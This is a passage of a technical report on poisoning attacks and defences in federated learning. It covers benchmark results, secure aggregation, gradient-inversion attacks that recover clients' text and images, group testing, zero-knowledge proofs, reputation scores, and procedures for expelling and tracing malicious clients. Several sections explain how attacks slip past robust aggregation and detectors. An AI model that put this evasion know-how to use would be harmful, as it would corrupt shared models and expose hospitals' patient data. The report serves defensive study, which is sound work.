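| FLAME | 37.5 | 35.4 | 37.9 | 37.3 | 43.3 | 80.1 |
| FLDetector | 34.5 | 37.8 | 34.5 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| FLCert | 37.9 | 40.0 | 37.8 | 37.7 | 38.2 | 90.0 |

FLDetector flags clients that behave inconsistently over time, so it misses PoisonedFL's clients, which behave consistently. FLAME did best overall. On a dataset of shopping habits, its error rate rose only from 12.3% to 28.1%.

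Xie and colleagues also tested defences designed specifically against PoisonedFL. One flagged clients whose updates kept the same signs from round to round. It reliably detected the fake clients until they began flipping about 8% of the signs at random, which weakened the attack only slightly.

The proportion of attackers is similar to one malicious hospital among six, but there is more than one attacker. A group can send identical fake updates that help each other get selected under a rule such as Multi-Krum, which a lone hospital can't do. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their attack and the older ones are harder to carry out when the clients are verified institutions. Attackers may not need to collude, though, since *XFED* (2026) describes an attack that gets past eight defences without any coordination between the malicious clients.

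### Using history, chance and several defences at once

Small, persistent biases are easier to limit if the server uses information from earlier rounds. Each client can send momentum, a running average of its updates, and the server can apply centred clipping around the previous combined update. If the running average keeps 90% of its old value each round and takes 10% from the new update, independent random variation shrinks to 23% of its former size (√(0.1/1.9)). An attacker who wants to stay within the spread of honest clients must shrink the bias by the same factor.

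Momentum doesn't remove lasting differences between hospitals. A children's hospital, for example, has unusual patients in every round. Momentum also makes updates slower to reflect new information. PoisonedFL might exploit the history of updates, since a steady push in one direction gradually shifts the reference point that centred clipping uses. Xie and colleagues did not test the attack against centred clipping.

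The server could also choose a defence at random each round, so that the attacker can't tailor its update to one rule. This works only if an update that gets past one rule fails against another. In the first example, choosing at random between the plain average, the median and Krum would still move the parameter by −0.015 per round on average, because all three move it in the same direction. Random choice wouldn't hinder PoisonedFL much either, because that attack isn't tailored to a particular defence. The federation would also be less protected in rounds when the server chose a weaker rule.

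Combining defences forces an attacker to satisfy several conditions at once. FLAME combines clustering, shortening and noise, which probably explains why it resisted PoisonedFL better than most defences. But when there was no attack, its error rate on the shopping data was 12.3%, compared with 8.7% for plain averaging.

### Certified defences

A certified defence guarantees that no attack of a given size can change certain predictions, whatever method the attacker uses. FLCert does this by dividing the clients into groups, training a separate model for each group and taking a vote over their predictions. A malicious client can corrupt only its own group's model. If eight of ten models predict "malignant" and two predict "benign", two malicious clients can at most reduce the result to 6–4, but three could produce a tie.

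The guarantee is useless if most of the groups contain attackers. In the tests by Xie and colleagues, FLCert had ten groups and 240 fake clients, so every group almost certainly contained some. The method is better suited to a federation with one malicious hospital, but such a federation has few clients to divide. If six hospitals formed three pairs, each model would learn from only two hospitals. The guarantee would cover only the patients on whom all three models agree, and it would not mean that their answer is correct. Dividing the clients reduced accuracy even when there were 1,200 of them. Without an attack, FLCert's error rate on the shopping data was 18.3%, more than twice that of plain averaging.

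CRFL certifies predictions against backdoors of limited size. The server limits the size of the model's parameters and adds noise to them during training, then makes predictions with randomly altered copies of the model. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested CRFL on photographs against seven targeted attacks, most of them backdoors. Average accuracy with CRFL was 53.9%, compared with 64.2% under plain averaging, and the attacks succeeded slightly more often (63.4% compared with 57.9%). The attacks were probably larger than the certificate covers.

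### Comparing attacks and defences under one protocol

That test was part of a larger benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences. Zhang, Liu and colleagues ran every combination on two image datasets, using two training methods and both even and uneven data (α = 0.5), which gave 2,040 settings. They used 20 or 50 clients, all of which took part in every round.

The most harmful attacks depended on how much the clients' data differed. The table gives the accuracy in per cent on handwritten digits, averaged over the defences, when clients sent an update after every training step:

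| Attack | Even data | Uneven data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9 | 93.7 |
| Reversed sign | 51.5 | 42.3 |
| Random noise | 58.0 | 66.2 |
| Inner-product manipulation | 67.3 | 42.1 |
| Fang | 67.6 | 45.9 |
| Min-Max | 87.2 | 27.6 |
| Min-Sum | 87.9 | 26.0 |
| A Little Is Enough | 88.7 | 31.6 |

The three attacks whose updates stay closest to the range of honest updates were the weakest when data was spread evenly across clients and the strongest when it was spread unevenly. This is expected, because honest updates vary more when data is uneven, so malicious updates can deviate further and still stay close to that range. The change was much smaller on photographs.

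The ranking of defences also changed. The next table gives average accuracy under eight untargeted attacks when clients made several passes over their data between rounds, as hospitals might. It includes DnC, which finds the direction in which the updates differ most and removes the clients furthest along it.

| Defence | Digits: even | Uneven | Photographs: even | Uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 75.1 | 56.5 | 63.5 | 56.8 |
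| Krum | 72.0 | 45.8 | 73.7 | 57.5 |
| Median | 85.9 | 59.7 | 71.7 | 71.0 |
| Centred clipping | 84.7 | 62.4 | 67.3 | 64.1 |
| FLTrust | 93.3 | 90.8 | 72.7 | 70.8 |
| DnC | 97.6 | 74.5 | 76.5 | 75.4 |
| FLAME | 85.9 | 70.9 | 75.3 | 68.0 |

DnC was the best defence when the digit data was split evenly among clients, but FLTrust beat it by 16 points when the split was uneven. FLTrust had the advantage of trusted data with the same distribution as the clients' data. Results also depended on how long clients trained before sending an update. On the uneven split, FoolsGold was the second-best defence when clients sent an update after every step (81.1%), but it did worse than plain averaging when they trained for longer, scoring only 41.5%.

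No defence was best against every type of attack. On photographs, the targeted attacks succeeded 46.3% of the time against FLTrust, but 8.6% against Multi-Krum and 17.9% against FLAME. Zhang, Liu and colleagues conclude that almost no defence is robust when clients' data are uneven.

Programming errors can also make published results wrong. While building their backdoor benchmark, Dao and colleagues found that the published code for the A3FL attack gave poisoned images values that real images can't have. Correcting this made the attack much weaker. The code for another attack, 3DFed, contained a faulty version of the DeepSight defence, which made DeepSight look worse than it was.

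Chen and colleagues found that several attacks became unstable or visibly reduced the model's ordinary accuracy under practical conditions. They concluded that research often overstates the risk, but they studied plain averaging with randomly selected clients, so this conclusion applies mainly to federated learning on phones.

### Tests with real hospitals

Most benchmarks use 20 to 100 simulated clients, according to *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*. That paper tested eight aggregation rules on three FLamby datasets with four or six clients each, and every client took a turn as the attacker. The table shows the results when the hospital with more than half of the images in the skin cancer dataset attacked with false labels, reversed signs, noise or inner-product manipulation. Accuracy gives every diagnosis equal weight, and losses are in percentage points.

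| Rule | Accuracy without attack (equal weights) | Lost with the hospital's data | Lost to the attack | Lost to the attack, weighted by dataset size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 49.6% | 10.6 | 8.5 | 17.6 |
| Median | 44.3% | 7.5 | 3.8 | 25.1 |
| Geometric median | 44.2% | 7.7 | 3.3 | 19.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 46.5% | 9.1 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Centred clipping | 49.4% | 10.4 | 2.9 | 16.1 |

With equal weights, the robust rules prevented more than half of the damage from the attack itself, and centred clipping did almost no harm when every client was honest. Weighting clients by dataset size made most of the rules far more vulnerable. The trimmed mean was an exception because it removed extreme values before applying the weights.

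The benefit was less clear on the heart disease records. With equal weights, accuracy averaged over all attackers and attacks was 64.3% under plain averaging and between 64.1% and 65.0% under the robust rules.

These results come from linear models, which in the skin cancer case were trained on features from a fixed neural network. The tests also left out Fang's attack, Min-Max and PoisonedFL, so they don't show how well the rules would protect six hospitals from an attacker who searches for the most harmful update or keeps pushing the model in one direction.

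## How can malicious clients be found when individual updates are hidden?

Nearly all the detectors described so far examine each client's update separately. Under secure aggregation, the server receives only the sum of the updates, so it can't run these detectors. Federations accept this limitation because an individual update can reveal the records it came from. A few methods try to find malicious clients anyway, mostly by giving up a little privacy or using far more computing time.

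### What an update reveals

Anyone who has the shared model and a client's update can search for training data that would have produced that update. Early attacks started from random images and adjusted them until they produced an update that matched the client's. Text was harder to recover because words, unlike pixels, can't be adjusted gradually. *DAGER*, published in 2024, was the first method to recover whole batches of text exactly.

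Attacks that reconstruct training images from updates have also improved. In *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) recovered 94% to 100% of the photographs in batches of up to 128, using a single round's update from an honestly trained network. Each update came from one batch, so a hospital that trains on many batches before sending an update is probably a harder target.

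A server can try to reconstruct data from clients' updates without breaking the protocol. *TIGER* (2026), which reconstructs text, assumes a server that only analyses the updates it receives. A server that also tampers with the shared model can extract more, but clients might notice the tampering if they audit the model.

### How masks hide an update

In secure aggregation, every two clients agree on a secret random number, called a mask. One of them adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. The three hospitals with brain scans can illustrate this. Multiplied by their dataset sizes, their updates to one parameter were 31.10, 7.24 and −14.80 (the masks are invented):

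| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted update | 31.10 | 7.24 | −14.80 | 23.54 |
| Mask of A and B | +50 | −50 | | 0 |
| Mask of A and C | +20 | | −20 | 0 |
| Mask of B and C | | +70 | −70 | 0 |
| Sent to the server | 101.10 | 27.24 | −104.80 | 23.54 |

The masks cancel in the sum, so the server gets the correct total of 23.54. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) describes the protocol in more detail. The masks are very large and the results wrap around like hours on a clock, so a masked value could stand for any update. If a client drops out, its partners' masks no longer cancel, but the remaining clients can reconstruct the missing masks from backup information they exchanged beforehand.

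Suppose hospital C multiplies its update by 100. It sends −1,570, and the total becomes −1,441.66. The server can see that the total is absurd but can't tell which of the three hospitals caused it. With a subtler attack, even the total would look normal.

A malicious client can also use a mask that doesn't match its partner's, which leaves the difference between them in the total. Lycklama and colleagues point out that the original protocol guarantees privacy but not a correct sum.

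Some robust aggregation is still possible. The server can calculate each of RFA's weighted averages with secure aggregation, although this doesn't identify the attacker.

### The sum can leak as well

Secure aggregation hides each client's update from the server, but every client still receives the new shared model. From this it can work out the average update, and then the average of the other K − 1 clients:

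average of the others = (K · average of all − own update) / (K − 1)

Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, showed that a curious client can recover other clients' sentences from this average. The attack works on language models and repeats four steps:

1. The attacker finds out which words (strictly, tokens, which are words or parts of words) the other clients' texts contained. In many models, each token has its own row of parameters, and training changes only the rows of tokens that occur.
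2. It builds candidate sentences from these tokens, guided by the average update and by how probable each sentence is under the model.
3. It calculates the update each candidate would have caused and keeps the candidates whose contribution is present in the average.
4. It subtracts the contributions of the recovered sentences, which makes the remaining ones easier to find.

In one test, the average combined updates from four clients, each with 32 short sentences from film reviews. The first pass recovered 51 of the 128 sentences, and seven more passes recovered another 49. Every recovered sentence was correct. In the best case, the attack recovered 80.2% of the sentences from averages where earlier methods had recovered none exactly.

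The attack works fully only on one family of language models, and recovery falls towards zero as the average covers more text. With texts of up to 96 tokens, a third of the sentences it returned were wrong. Adding random noise to the updates stopped the attack at every noise level tested, while limiting the length of the updates had no effect. But noise also makes the model less accurate, and Lycklama and colleagues consider noise alone impractical for hiding individual updates in many situations because so much is needed.

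### Testing overlapping groups

Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues (2025), in *FedGT*, propose a compromise in which the server sees the sums of small groups. The idea comes from medicine, where a laboratory can mix samples from several people and test the mixture once. A negative result clears everyone in the group. In FedGT, the server does the following:

1. It assigns the clients to overlapping groups.
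2. It uses secure aggregation within each group, so it learns each group's combined model but no single client's.
3. It tests each combined model for signs of poisoning.
4. It infers from the pattern of positive and negative results which clients are probably malicious. This step is called decoding.
5. It removes those clients and continues training with the rest, using secure aggregation for all of them together.

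Xhemrishi and colleagues illustrate this with five clients in two groups, {1, 2, 4} and {2, 3, 5}. If the tests make no errors, a single malicious client produces one of three patterns:

| Malicious client | Group {1, 2, 4} | Group {2, 3, 5} | Clients cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 4 | positive | negative | 2, 3, 5 |
| 2 | positive | positive | none |
| 3 or 5 | negative | positive | 1, 2, 4 |

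Suppose only client 3 is malicious. Then only the second test is positive. The negative first test clears clients 1, 2 and 4, which leaves 3 and 5 as suspects. The server can't tell which of them is malicious, or whether both are. Testing a third group that contains client 3 but not client 5 would show whether client 3 is malicious.

Tests can be wrong, so FedGT calculates the probability that each client is malicious instead of clearing clients outright. If each client has a 20% chance of being malicious and each test is wrong 5% of the time, the same two results give clients 3 and 5 a probability of 49% each, client 2 a probability of 5%, and clients 1 and 4 a probability of 2% each. Client 2 has a higher probability than clients 1 and 4 because it could have caused the positive result.

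FedGT has two decoding rules. The first estimates the number of malicious clients from the number of negative tests and flags that many, starting with the most suspect. In the example, the most likely number is one, so the server must choose at random between clients 3 and 5. The second rule flags every client whose probability of being malicious exceeds a threshold, so it would flag both or neither. It misses fewer attackers than the first rule but raises more false alarms.

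### How much privacy the groups preserve

Overlapping groups can reveal more than their size suggests, because the server can add and subtract their totals. Suppose it forms every possible pair of the three hospitals. The totals are 38.34 for A and B, 16.30 for A and C, and −7.56 for B and C. The server can then calculate

(38.34 + 16.30 + 7.56) / 2 = 31.10

which is exactly hospital A's update. The groups therefore have to be chosen so that no combination of totals isolates a few clients. In the five-client example, every combination includes at least three clients, so privacy is as good as under secure aggregation with three.

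This guarantee covers only what the server can learn from the group totals. If the server flagged client 3 and then added up the same updates from clients 1, 2, 4 and 5, it could subtract the first group's total and obtain client 5's update. To avoid this, the server should wait until the remaining clients have trained again and combine their new updates.

In their main experiments, Xhemrishi and colleagues assigned 15 clients to eight groups of four, which gives the same privacy as secure aggregation with four clients. They considered this sufficient because earlier research had found that combining even a few models protects well against reconstruction. The attack by Shrikanth and colleagues weakens this argument, at least for language models, since it recovered 78% of the sentences from the averaged updates of four clients.

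### How well group testing works

To test a group, the server measures the combined model's accuracy on 100 validation examples. It also reduces the last layer's parameters to one number that captures how the groups differ most, then clusters the groups by these two values. Groups in the cluster with the highest average accuracy count as negative, and all others count as positive. For targeted attacks, the server uses accuracy on the attacked class instead of overall accuracy. With ten classes, only about ten of the validation examples belong to that class, so one more error lowers the measured accuracy by about ten percentage points.

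Xhemrishi and colleagues ran the group tests only once, in the first or fifth round. In one experiment on CIFAR-10 photographs, five of the 15 clients labelled horses as deer. The table gives the attack accuracy, the share of horses that the final model classified as deer:

| Defence | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | nearly 40% |
| RFA | 25.2% |
| FedGT, estimated number of attackers | 18.3% |
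| FedGT, threshold | 5.3% |

The threshold rule came close to an ideal defence that removes exactly the malicious clients, with a slight loss of overall accuracy. Multi-Krum did very poorly, even though it was given the number of malicious clients. FedGT did less well against an untargeted attack, in which malicious clients changed every label. On the photographs, both versions matched RFA with up to four malicious clients but did worse with five.

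FedGT's published error rates imply that, for the targeted attacks on photographs, its estimated-number rule misjudged an average of 2.6 of the 15 clients and its threshold rule misjudged 4.1. On the skin images from ISIC2019, the dataset behind FLamby's skin cancer task, the averages were 2.6 and 5.9. With this many errors, a hospital federation could hardly expel members based on FedGT's results alone.

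The skin images came from different imaging systems, so the clients' data differed greatly. The attackers labelled melanomas as harmless moles. FedGT reduced the attack accuracy further than the ideal defence did, because it also removed some honest clients with atypical data. Xhemrishi and colleagues regard this as a benefit because those clients made the shared model worse, but that holds only if the model doesn't need to work for those clients' patients. Under an untargeted attack with three or more malicious clients, the threshold rule did worse than RFA on the skin images. In some runs, it had removed clients with typical data and kept those with unusual data.

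A round with group tests takes about twice as much communication as ordinary secure aggregation, and the other rounds need no extra communication. RFA takes about three times as much as ordinary secure aggregation in every round.

### When group testing fails

If every group contains an attacker, the tests can't show that any client is honest, and the server has no clean group for comparison. In the five-client example, client 2 alone can cause this, and so can eight of the ten possible pairs of attackers. Xhemrishi and colleagues chose the eight groups of four so that five randomly placed attackers would contaminate all of them at most 20% of the time. Under the same 20% limit, the design can handle up to eight attackers with 30 clients in 12 groups of six. A federation of four hospitals has too few members to form many groups without revealing individual updates.

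FedGT also assumes offline data poisoning, which Xhemrishi and colleagues consider the most realistic attack on a cross-silo federation. When they tested attackers that chose new false labels in every round, FedGT did better than RFA and Multi-Krum on the photographs and skin images. But a client that controls its training software could send honest updates in the test round and poisoned ones afterwards. The server could repeat the tests to catch it, but this would require more communication.

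### Calculating distances without seeing the updates

Another approach is to run an existing detector on encrypted updates. This usually relies on secret sharing, which splits a number into pieces that reveal nothing until enough of them are combined. For example, to share the number 5 among three clients, its owner can choose a random slope, such as 3, and use the line 5 + 3x. The first client receives the line's value at x = 1, which is 8, the second receives 11 (x = 2), and the third receives 14 (x = 3). Any two clients can reconstruct the line and find the 5 at x = 0, but one client can't, because lines through its single point can have any value at x = 0.

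In BREA, a system from 2021, the clients share their updates in this way and use the pieces to calculate the distance between each pair of updates. The server recovers these distances and uses Multi-Krum to select which updates to include. This identifies updates that lie far from the others, but a poisoned update close to the honest ones still passes, and an update from a hospital with unusual patients may be rejected.

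The distances might also reveal something about the data. *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) counts them as a privacy leak, while Xhemrishi and colleagues say it is unclear whether they reveal anything more. BREA's computing time grows roughly with the cube of the number of clients. Based on the comparison in *EIFFeL*, a round with updates of 1,000 numbers would take about 3 seconds with 50 clients and more than 3 minutes with 250, so the number of clients is not the main obstacle for a small federation.

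### Proving that an update is within bounds

A client can also use a zero-knowledge proof to show the server that its hidden update meets a condition, without revealing anything else about the update. In RoFL, each client first sends a commitment, which hides the update but prevents the client from changing it later. The client then proves that the update's length is within a limit, or that no single entry is too large. The server can set the length limit at 1.5 times the median length that clients report. If a proof fails, the server knows which client sent it.

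Like ordinary norm bounding, this stops model replacement, but it doesn't show that the client trained on correct data. Lycklama and colleagues tested a malicious client that took part in every round and stayed within the limit. It made the model misread common inputs less than 10% of the time, but for rare ones, such as sevens written in the European style or photographs of Southwest Airlines planes, its success rate reached 50% after 75 rounds on the digits and 500 on the photographs. Poisoning only the data was at least about half as effective.

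Lycklama and colleagues consider such persistent attacks unlikely among hundreds of thousands of phones, but silos normally train in every round.

The proofs are also expensive. The table gives results for 48 clients that trained a photograph classifier with 273,000 parameters for 160 rounds:

| Method | Accuracy | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation only | 86% | 57 minutes |
| Proof of length | 85% | 100 hours (extrapolated) |
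| Proof of length, compressed updates | 82% | 9.2 hours |
| Proof for a random sample of entries | 85% | 5.8 hours |

The last method works because the server chooses the sample after the clients have committed to their updates. If 0.5% of the entries exceed the limit, a sample of about 3,700 entries will miss them all once in 100 million attempts. If only ten entries exceed it, the same sample has a 13% chance of including at least one of them. Lycklama and colleagues think an attack confined to so few parameters would have to be extremely sophisticated.

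Without these shortcuts, a fast computer took 157 seconds to prove the length of an update with 262,000 entries, and the client had to send 75 megabytes. Both figures grow in proportion to model size, so a network with 11.2 million parameters would need almost two hours and 3.2 gigabytes per client in every round. A hospital might manage these proofs only for a small model.

### Letting clients check each other

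EIFFeL can enforce a wider range of conditions than RoFL. Each client splits its update, and a proof that it meets the conditions, into secret shares and distributes them to the other clients, which jointly verify the proof. The server then receives only the sum of the updates that passed. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tested limits on an update's length and on its distance from an update calculated from public data. They also tested two rules that compare an update's direction with a reference.

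Everyone knows the rule in advance. An honest hospital with unusual data can therefore check whether its update will pass before sending it, but an attacker can do the same and adjust its update until it just passes. Falsified records also pass if the resulting update looks normal. The server set the limits using 10,000 public images, which may not represent every hospital's data.

With 100 clients, ten of them malicious, EIFFeL took 2.4 seconds per round for handwritten digits and 20.5 seconds for photographs. These times are short partly because the clients compressed their updates. For the photographs, they reduced 273,000 numbers to 10,000, which lowered accuracy by about 7%. Each client still transferred 132 megabytes per round. The security proof requires that fewer than about a third of the clients are malicious. As stated, it covers one malicious client only if there are at least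 seven clients in total, so it would not apply to the six German radiology hospitals.

Checks take less computation if a federation has two servers that don't share information. Hospital C could split its −14.80 into 40.00 for one server and −54.80 for the other. Neither server can learn anything about the update from its number alone, but together they can calculate sums and check limits. ELSA uses this approach to limit the length of updates, so updates from poisoned data still pass if they are within the limit. If the two servers collude, they can read every update. According to Lycklama and colleagues, companies have struggled to find a second operator that everyone trusts, even among non-profit organisations. Hospitals may find this easier, since two members could run the servers, or a university could run one.

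### Scoring groups that change every round

*SMTFL* (Zhao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) relies on groups of three clients that change every round, rather than on proofs. In each group, one client splits its update into two random parts and gives one to each partner. The partners mix these parts with their own updates, and one of them sends the group's total to the server. Each client also adds an offset that only it and the server know, so its partners can't read its update.

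The server checks how the group's total changes the shared model's accuracy. If accuracy falls by more than a set amount, all three clients lose a point, and if it rises by more than that amount, they gain one. The server removes clients whose score falls too low.

Suppose one of six hospitals is malicious and always lowers its group's accuracy, so it loses a point in every round. Each honest hospital is grouped with two of the other five, so it shares a group with the attacker 40% of the time. After seven rounds, the attacker has lost seven points and an honest hospital has lost 2.8 on average. With only three hospitals, the group never changes, so all three always have the same score.

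Zhao and colleagues tested the method with 150 clients, a quarter of them malicious. At the best threshold, it found all the malicious clients and flagged at most 4.4% of the honest ones. False alarms became more common when the clients' data differed strongly. Like other tests of overall accuracy, the method would probably miss backdoors and small numbers of false labels. Zhao and colleagues say the server needs no clean data of its own, but it must have some reliable examples to measure accuracy.

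The calculations are light, but the server has to store encrypted copies of past updates, about 256 megabytes per client for the photographs. Privacy also depends on clients refusing to collude with the server, because two partners and the server could together uncover the third client's update. Zhao and colleagues argue that honest clients would refuse because they would expose their own updates too, but a malicious client that sends invented updates would not expose any real ones.

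### Trusting the hardware

Some processors can run software in a protected area that even the computer's owner can't read or change. In a process called remote attestation, the processor also signs a statement identifying the software, which others can verify. If the server runs in such an area, clients can check that it will release only the combined model before they send it their encrypted updates. The server software can then apply any of the detectors in this report without showing individual updates to the operator, but the detectors will still produce the same false alarms and missed detections.

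Clients can use the same hardware to prove that they ran the approved training software. As long as the hardware's protection holds, this prevents model poisoning and false dataset sizes, but it doesn't stop clients from training on false labels or poisoned images.

Hardware avoids the overhead of proving every parameter, but every member needs suitable processors and has to trust their manufacturer. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from the protected areas of these processors by observing side effects such as timing. FLAIRS, a detection system that depends on this kind of hardware, doesn't support clients with different data distributions, according to Zhao and colleagues.

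## How is a client excluded, and can its influence be removed?

When a detector flags a client, the server can drop the client's update for that round or give the client less weight, or the federation can suspend the client while someone investigates, or expel it. These responses differ mainly in how much harm they do if the flag is wrong. An honest hospital that loses one update can make up for it in the next round. If the federation expels an honest hospital, the federation loses access to its patient data and probably its goodwill.

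None of these responses removes what the client has already contributed to the shared model, so a federation that expels an attacker also has to decide how to repair the model.

### How much a flag proves

Suppose a federation has 20 clients, one of them malicious. In each round, its detector catches the malicious client 90% of the time and wrongly flags each honest one 5% of the time. An average round then produces 0.9 correct flags and 19 × 0.05 = 0.95 false ones, so the probability that a flagged client is malicious is

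0.9 / (0.9 + 0.95) ≈ 49%

This calculation assumes there is an attacker. If only one in ten such federations has one, correct flags fall to an average of 0.09 per round and false flags rise slightly to 0.995, so only 8% of flags are correct.

Reducing false alarms would help more than catching more attackers. In the federation with one attacker, a detector that never missed it would raise the share of flagged clients that are attackers from 49% to only 51%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise that share to 83%.

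How certain the federation needs to be depends on the response. A response is worthwhile if the probability that the client is malicious exceeds

harm done if it is honest / (harm done if it is honest + harm prevented if it is malicious)

Suppose, using invented values, that dropping one update does 1 unit of harm if the client is honest and prevents 3 units if it is malicious. The server should then drop the update if the probability that the client is malicious is above 25%. If expelling the client does 90 units of harm when it is honest and prevents 30 units when it is malicious, the threshold for expulsion is 75%. If 49% of flagged clients are malicious, the server should therefore drop a flagged client's update but not expel the client.

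Repeated flags are much stronger evidence if the detector's errors are independent. The malicious client has a 73% chance of being flagged three times in a row (0.9³), while each honest client has about a 1 in 8,000 chance (0.05³). A client with three consecutive flags therefore has a 99.7% probability of being malicious. The federation should not expel clients at the first flag, because that would remove about 64% of the honest ones within 20 rounds.

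A detector's errors on an honest client with unusual data are not independent from round to round. The detector would have the same average false alarm rate of 5% if it never flagged 18 of the honest clients but flagged the 19th, perhaps a children's hospital, in 95% of rounds. That hospital would have an 86% chance of being flagged three times in a row, higher than the attacker's chance. A client flagged three times in a row would then be the attacker only 46% of the time, and a client flagged ten times in a row only 37% of the time.

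### Reputation scores

Younesi, Kiss and colleagues (2025), in *FLARE*, replace the single flag with a reputation that rises and falls between 0 and 1. (The method is unrelated to NVIDIA FLARE, a software framework for federated learning.) Every client starts at 0.5. In each round, the server scores a client on three things:

- **Consistency:** how closely the direction of its update matches its own earlier updates.
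- **Anomaly:** how far its update lies from the round's average, relative to the usual variation. The score is 1 up to a distance d of 2.5 and exp(−0.5·(d − 2.5)) beyond it, so at a distance of 4.5 it is 0.37.
- **Reliability:** how regularly it takes part and how much its response times vary.

The server combines the three scores, using weights that change during training, and judges whether the client behaved acceptably. It then updates the client's reputation R:

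after acceptable behaviour: new R = min(R + 0.05, 1)

after suspicious behaviour: new R = max(R − 0.15, 0)

A threshold Θ determines how much the client's next update counts:

| Reputation | Class | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Θ or more | trusted | 1 |
| from Θ/2 to Θ | suspicious | R/Θ |
| below Θ/2 | untrusted | 0 |

With Θ = 0.5, a new client has full weight. One suspicious round lowers its reputation to 0.35 and its weight to 0.7, and a second lowers its reputation to 0.20, which excludes it. One good round would readmit it at half weight, and five more would restore its full weight. An established client with a reputation of 1 could do more damage, attacking four times at full weight, once at 0.8 and once at 0.5 before the server excluded it.

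Younesi and colleagues made the penalty three times the reward so that attackers can't protect their reputation by alternating between good and bad behaviour. But a client can still misbehave in one round out of four without losing reputation on average. The alternating attackers in their tests misbehaved in 30% of rounds, just above this limit. An honest hospital that the server flags as suspicious in 30% of rounds would lose reputation at the same rate.

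The threshold also changes during training. It starts at 0.5, rises by up to 0.4 as the model stabilizes, and falls when the server detects many anomalies. If 20% of clients look suspicious, it falls by 0.1. This protects honest clients from excessive filtering, but it also lets a group of attackers make the rule more lenient.

The published pseudocode does not fully match this description. It recalculates each client's reputation from the three scores before combining the updates, so the running total mainly affects which clients the server selects. If every client takes part in every round, the +0.05 and −0.15 steps would have little or no effect. The pseudocode also multiplies each client's weight by its reported dataset size, which a malicious client can overstate.

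The experiments had 100 clients, ten of which trained in each of 200 rounds. When malicious clients sent random noise, accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs was 92.2% with 5% of clients malicious and 85.1% with 30%. Without the gradual weights, accuracy with 30% of clients malicious fell to 76.7%, which suggests that reducing a client's influence can work better than excluding it.

FLARE failed against A Little Is Enough, the attack that stays within the spread of honest updates. With 20% of clients malicious, accuracy was 29.3% on the photographs and 22.6% on pictures of house numbers. The paper prints the same digits in another table as F1 scores, which it describes as a measure of detection. That table also gives high F1 scores for runs with no attackers to detect, so the scores probably measure image classification, which makes them poor evidence of how often FLARE identifies the right clients.

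Younesi and colleagues leave cross-silo federations to future work. The reliability score would add little there, because organisations rarely miss a round. An investigator could still use reputation to see when a client's behaviour changed and compare that with the client's own logs.

### Who decides, and on what evidence?

The server can drop an update or lower a client's weight automatically, because both are easy to reverse. Suspension and expulsion affect an organisation's rights under its contract, so people should make those decisions. For exclusion to work, the contract needs to state who can suspend a member, what evidence justifies expulsion and how the member can appeal.

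It makes sense to let the server's operator suspend a client for a short time without the members' approval, because an attacker could keep training in every round while the operator waited a month for a members' meeting. Expulsion is less urgent and harder to reverse. The members could vote on it, but some may compete with the accused organisation and could use a false alarm to get rid of it. In a federation of three, two members can always outvote the third. An outside panel would be fairer, especially if it included someone who understands the data, such as a radiologist or a fraud investigator.

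The panel needs more than the detector's scores, which can show that an update was unusual but not why. If the contract gives an auditor access to the client's systems, and the client has kept the records, software version and random settings it used, the auditor can repeat the training from one flagged round. If this produces a clearly different update from the one the server received, someone may have manipulated the update. If the two match, the software probably worked as intended, and the auditor can have an expert relabel a sample of the records. A signed fingerprint of the dataset, made before each round, would make it harder for the client to show the auditor different records.

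An accused hospital also needs to know which rounds the server flagged and why, or it can't defend itself. But giving every suspect the detector's exact thresholds would help attackers evade it. A reasonable compromise is to show the full evidence to an independent reviewer and a summary to the hospital.

Many flagged clients will be faulty rather than malicious, like the sites with wrong labels in the brain tumour federation. A federation should have a way to readmit them. A hospital that has repaired its export script could return at reduced weight until its updates pass the usual checks. A hospital that was hacked should also replace the digital credentials that identify it to the server.

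Common federated learning software lets the operator refuse a particular organisation. NVIDIA FLARE gives each site a signed certificate, and Flower can restrict a federation to clients whose cryptographic keys the operator has approved. Flower also includes the aggregation rules Krum, median and trimmed mean. Decisions to expel a member, and any appeals, still have to be made outside the software.

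Regulation gives little guidance on when to exclude a client. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. It also covers "model poisoning", but there the term means tampering with pre-trained components rather than with clients' updates. The Act classifies many medical devices and credit-scoring systems as high-risk, but makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. As passed in 2024, the Act's high-risk requirements were to apply to credit scoring from August 2026 and to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

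The American standards agency NIST deals with malicious clients more directly in AI 100-2, its voluntary 2025 guide to attacks on machine learning. The guide warns that determined attackers can get around robust aggregation, and that limiting the size of updates or adding noise gives only partial protection and usually lowers accuracy.

### Tracing a harmful output back to its source

A federation discovers some attacks only after it has started using the model. For example, a radiologist might notice that the model classified an obvious malignant tumour as benign on a scan with a strange mark in the corner. FLForensics, the method in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, uses this one error to search for the clients that caused it.

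During training, the server stores the shared model and every client's update at regular checkpoints, by default every tenth round. After the error, it calculates an influence score for each client i:

sᵢ = −Σ αₜ · (gradient of the loss for the scan with the label "benign") · (client i's update in round t)

The sum covers the checkpoints, and αₜ is the learning rate. The gradient shows which changes to the model would make the wrong answer less likely. A positive score therefore means the client's updates pushed the model towards the wrong answer.

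An honest hospital with many benign scans can also have a high score, because its updates make "benign" more likely for every scan. The server therefore calculates a second score, s′ᵢ, for a random image that it also labels "benign". An attacker that trained the model to react to the mark should have a high first score and a low second one. In an invented example:

| Client | Score for the marked scan (s) | Score for a random image (s′) | s′/s |
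|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | 8 | 1 | 0.13 |
| Hospital with many benign scans | 6 | 9 | 1.5 |
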